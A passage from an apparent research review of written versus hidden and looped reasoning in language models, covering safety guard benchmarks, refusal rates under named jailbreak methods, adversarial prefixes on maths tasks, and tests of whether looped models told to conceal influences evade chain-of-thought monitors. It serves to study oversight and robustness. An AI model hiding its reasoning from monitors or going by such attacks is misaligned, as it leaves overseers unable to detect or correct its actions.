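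One written token carries at most about 17 bits. A hidden state in Ouro-1.4B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so it could hold up to 32,768 bits, although the next loop probably can't use much of that capacity. One token may be enough for a safety judgment, since choosing between "harmful" and "harmless" takes a single bit. The bigger drawback of writing is that it forces a choice. If a model favors the harmless reading 60 to 40 and writes only that reading down, the text doesn't show how close the decision was, whereas a hidden state could represent both readings.

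Whether written reasoning or looping takes less sequential computation depends on the length of the reply. Suppose an ordinary 24-layer model writes 300 tokens of reasoning, while a looped model runs its 24 layers four times per token and writes no reasoning. Each then gives a 200-token reply. The table counts the layers that must run one after another, treating the whole prompt as a single pass.

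| Model | Before the reply starts | During the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, written reasoning | 7,224 | 4,800 | 12,024 |
| 24 layers, four loops | 96 | 19,200 | 19,296 |

The looped model starts its reply far sooner but finishes later, because each token of the reply also needs four loops. Hidden processing has a large advantage for a guard model that outputs only a five-token label, because the total would be 576 with loops and 7,344 with written reasoning.

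Some models use a method between the two. They add extra positions after the prompt, as writing does, but fill them with hidden states instead of words. CoLaGuard, the guard model with six hidden steps, computes the input to each new position as

input = α h + (1 − α) e,

where h is the last layer's hidden state at the previous position and e is an average of the vectors for possible next words, weighted by the model's probabilities. (A small trained component then adjusts the result.) With α = 1, the model would pass on only the hidden state. CoLaGuard's training lowers α to 0.6, because a pretrained model expects word vectors as input and can become unstable without them.

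### Guard models that reason before labelling

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* compares guards on five sets of prompts. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

| Guard | Reasoning | ToxicChat | HarmBench | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 64.5 | 82.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | Written | 73.4 | 82.0 | 76.8 | 88.2 | 82.8 | 80.6 |
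| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 53.1 | 98.9 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | None | 70.8 | 98.9 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written | 78.8 | 91.9 | 72.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| CoLaGuard 8B | Hidden | 75.3 | 93.5 | 73.5 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 84.2 |

GPT-4o is the cleanest test of written reasoning because only the instruction to reason changed. Its average score rose by more than six points, but its score fell slightly on HarmBench, where the requests are plainly harmful. This pattern is consistent with reasoning helping most on less obvious prompts, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this because each of the other sets mixes plain prompts with unclear ones.

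Written reasoning helps less among models trained as guards. WildGuard, which labels prompts without reasoning, averages within half a point of GuardReasoner across the test sets. But that average gives HarmBench's 239 prompts as much weight as ToxicChat's 2,853. When each set is weighted by its size, GuardReasoner leads by 80.8 to 77.7.

GuardReasoner and CoLaGuard were trained on the same 127,000 examples with written reasoning, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the reasoning's form. Their average scores are almost the same. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* reports that CoLaGuard ran 12.9 times as fast and used 22.4 times fewer tokens.

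To handle ambiguity, the guard ARBITER, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes the strongest cases that a prompt is harmless and that it is harmful, then weighs them. The paper argues that settling on one reading too early causes both false refusals and missed harms, especially with ambiguous prompts. Writing down both readings also avoids the forced choice described above.

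Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a faster version of ARBITER, called LR-GUARD, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. LR-GUARD replaces ARBITER's three pieces of text with 32 extra positions after the prompt: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and sixteen for the comparison. They trained the hidden states at these positions to resemble ARBITER's hidden states as it writes the matching text.

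Unlike CoLaGuard, LR-GUARD processes all 32 positions in a single pass, so none of its early layers receives a later layer's result before the verdict. It still scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine comparisons across three training sets and three test sets, and it ran 19 times as fast when handling one prompt at a time. The largest difference in either direction was 1.4 points. If feedback were essential for weighing two readings of a prompt, removing it should have lowered scores by more than this. A large model may already have enough layers to compare the readings in one pass, or few of the test prompts may have required comparing two readings.

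The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps more with prompts from unfamiliar sources, where a guard can't rely on phrasing it has seen in training. After training on AEGIS2.0, ARBITER scored 84.2 on WildGuardMix, which it had not seen, while an 8-billion-parameter guard that doesn't reason scored 82.1. But when ARBITER was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS2.0, it did no better than WildGuard, and both scored about 81.9. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) also found little advantage on text prompts. Its two label-only guards, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 78.0 and 77.8, compared with 78.7 for a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons. Most of the reasoning guard's remaining lead came from image-only prompts.

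### Reasoning over a written policy

*RSafe* (2025) describes a guard that reasons about whether a prompt violates any of the safety policies supplied by the operator. The paper argues that a model able to analyse an unfamiliar request doesn't need a training example of every possible misuse.

A policy could be especially useful when a request doesn't make the user's purpose clear. It can specify how to answer someone who asks about shoplifting methods without saying why, though it can't reveal whether that person owns a shop. The model then doesn't have to decide afresh for every wording, which removes one source of inconsistency. A looped model could read the same policy in its prompt, but written reasoning lets the operator see which rule the model applied and correct that rule if it produces bad decisions.

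### Longer reasoning and altered prompts

Wu, Xiong and colleagues argue in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) that long reasoning makes models more fragile. They gave Qwen3 models problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, with either no reasoning or a reasoning limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. They then altered the wording of the problems without changing the correct answers and repeated the test. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B under the more damaging of two alterations.

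| Reasoning limit | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, altered wording | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 tokens | 40.0% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

The paper calls this "alignment collapse", a strong term for a fall in maths scores. Longer reasoning still raised accuracy on the altered problems from 28.8% to 32.9%, but this gain of about 4 points was smaller than the 17.5-point gain on the original wording. A separate logic test supports the claim somewhat better. Raising the token limit from 2,048 to 4,096 reduced the same model's accuracy on altered problems from 79.6% to 73.3%, though both scores were above the 55.2% it achieved without reasoning.

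The refusal results are more worrying. The models refused over 99% of plain harmful requests with or without reasoning. The researchers then applied three published attack methods, FlipAttack, PAP and ArtPrompt. Reasoning can be switched on and off in both Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6, and in all six comparisons they refused less often with it on. Their refusal rates fell by 6 to 35 percentage points, with the largest drop for Qwen3-8B under FlipAttack, from 92.3% to 57.4%. For DeepSeek, the researchers had to compare two separately trained models, and the differences were smaller.

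These tests contained no harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the models judged requests less accurately or just became more willing to answer everything. But the results resemble those on Ouro, where extra loops also did more to help adversarial prompts than to stop them. More processing, whether written or hidden, doesn't seem to protect a model from a prompt designed to mislead it.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues blame the length of the text. As the reasoning grows, it takes up more of the model's attention and leaves less for the original request. They propose repeatedly adding the input back in as the model reasons, which needs no training and resembles a re-read loop. But longer text can't explain the results on Ouro, because looping adds no text.

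### A maths test of written and hidden reasoning

Wu, Xiong and colleagues compared written reasoning with none, while Chen, Li and colleagues, whose experiments with altered pictures were described earlier, compared it with hidden reasoning. Their text models feed hidden vectors back in as tokens, much as CoLaGuard does, so they are not looped models. The task was solving maths word problems, which is also quite different from recognising harm.

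The researchers put a five-token adversarial prefix, tailored to each model, in front of the problems. On a standard set of grade-school problems, the accuracy of CODI, a hidden-reasoning model, fell from 56.00% to 3.89%, a relative drop of 93%. Llama 3.2 1B, the model CODI was made from, writes out its reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 40.67% to 25.33%, a relative drop of 38%. The other four hidden-reasoning models all ended below 5%. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, which also writes out its reasoning, fell from 77.33% to 61.44%.

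To find where the damage occurred, the researchers swapped reasoning between the original and altered versions of each problem. They did this with CODI's hidden vectors and with Qwen3-0.6B's written text. The table gives accuracy for each combination.

| Problem | Reasoning taken from | Qwen3-0.6B (written) | CODI (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original problem | 70.7% | 56.0% |
| Original | Altered problem | 35.3% | 33.0% |
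| Altered | Altered problem | 32.3% | 2.7% |
| Altered | Original problem | 70.3% | 25.7% |

With sound reasoning in place, the altered prompt no longer lowered Qwen3's accuracy, but CODI recovered less than half of its original accuracy. The prefix must therefore also have affected CODI's answers without going through its hidden reasoning. The comparison slightly favors written reasoning, because a written solution usually contains the answer, and a model given that text may only have to copy it.

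Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of text gives a model more chances to detect and override an early mistake. Hidden-reasoning models typically use only around ten steps, so the difference could come from the amount of processing as much as from its form. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same amount of computation and include a looped model, which changes the hidden states of the prompt instead of only adding a few vectors after it.

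The two papers are compatible. Written reasoning can make a model easier to mislead than no reasoning, and hidden reasoning like CODI's can be even more fragile.

### Whether loops make reasoning harder to monitor

Developers can also read written reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch a system that is about to do something it shouldn't. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this form of oversight promising but imperfect, and fragile because design decisions could destroy it. Adding loops is one such decision, since a model that does more of its reasoning in hidden states may need to write less of it down.

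*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this happens. In most of the tasks, the prompt included a user's guess, which was correct. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on the guess. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it. At least half of its successes with the guess must be due to the guess, so a perfect monitor should flag at least half of them. The monitorability score is the share the monitor actually flags divided by this minimum, capped at 1. If the monitor flags 30%, the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6.

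The researchers ran two Ouro Thinking models with four, six and eight loops. In some tests they also told the models not to reveal what had influenced them. Under that instruction, scores on three of the eight tasks fell as the number of loops increased. The table shows the smaller model's results for one version of the instruction.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
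| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks, including one on safety questions. The models wrote about as much as before and gave about as many right answers, so neither shorter reasoning nor lower ability explains the falls. In some examples, the model with more loops stopped mentioning the guess, or mentioned it only to check an answer it had already worked out.

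Ouro normally runs four loops, so these results concern a model working beyond its usual setting. They don't show whether four loops are harder to monitor than one, which a developer choosing a looped design would want to know. The researchers left out the two-loop setting because the models repeated themselves too much on the hard tasks.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to hide the influence, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored higher than all six. The models had different training, and Nanbeige applies its 22 layers only twice, so this is weak evidence that looping is harmless, but it does count against the idea that any looped model must be hard to monitor. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post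 by Kuhn and colleagues, who found that deep recurrent models could be monitored less robustly than ordinary ones in one setting.

### GPT-6 Astra and hidden reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected. One such property is models' need to write their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best among the models tested.

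Astra may be partly looped. In a Fortune article, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model, following an earlier report in The Information. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the safety experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further. In October, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang still described Astra's looped design as speculation.

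Even if the reports are right, they don't establish that loops caused the jump from 6 minutes to 40. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By comparison, Ouro's four loops quadruple its depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that a larger ordinary model would also do more work per token and so need fewer written steps. He notes that in OpenAI's previous generation, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. Deeper models and larger models both do less of their work in text, so avoiding loops would not be enough to keep a model's reasoning visible.

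### Reading the reasons for a refusal

Written reasoning would also help researchers tell misreadings from overcautious refusals, which they could not do from Ouro's refusal rates. If a model writes "the user wants to stop a program" and then refuses the Python question, it probably understood the question. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasons are not always the ones that determined its answer.

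Hidden processing can be partly read, though less easily than written reasoning. Von Busch (2026), in a five-week student project, converted Huginn's hidden states into words after each loop and sometimes saw the answer change from wrong to right. Probes for harmfulness can also be trained on the hidden states from any loop. For a narrow question, such as whether the model has detected that a request is harmful, a probe may be more useful than a written explanation, but it is much less useful for discovering a reason that nobody thought to look for.

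Another compromise, used in LR-GUARD, is to generate written reasoning only when an operator wants an explanation. A second trained component turns the hidden states into text like ARBITER's, which gives the case for each reading and compares them. But the guard has already made its decision, and the component learned to reproduce ARBITER's reasoning, so a fluent explanation could still misstate why LR-GUARD flagged the prompt. Researchers could check this by altering the hidden states for one reading and seeing whether the explanation and the verdict change together.
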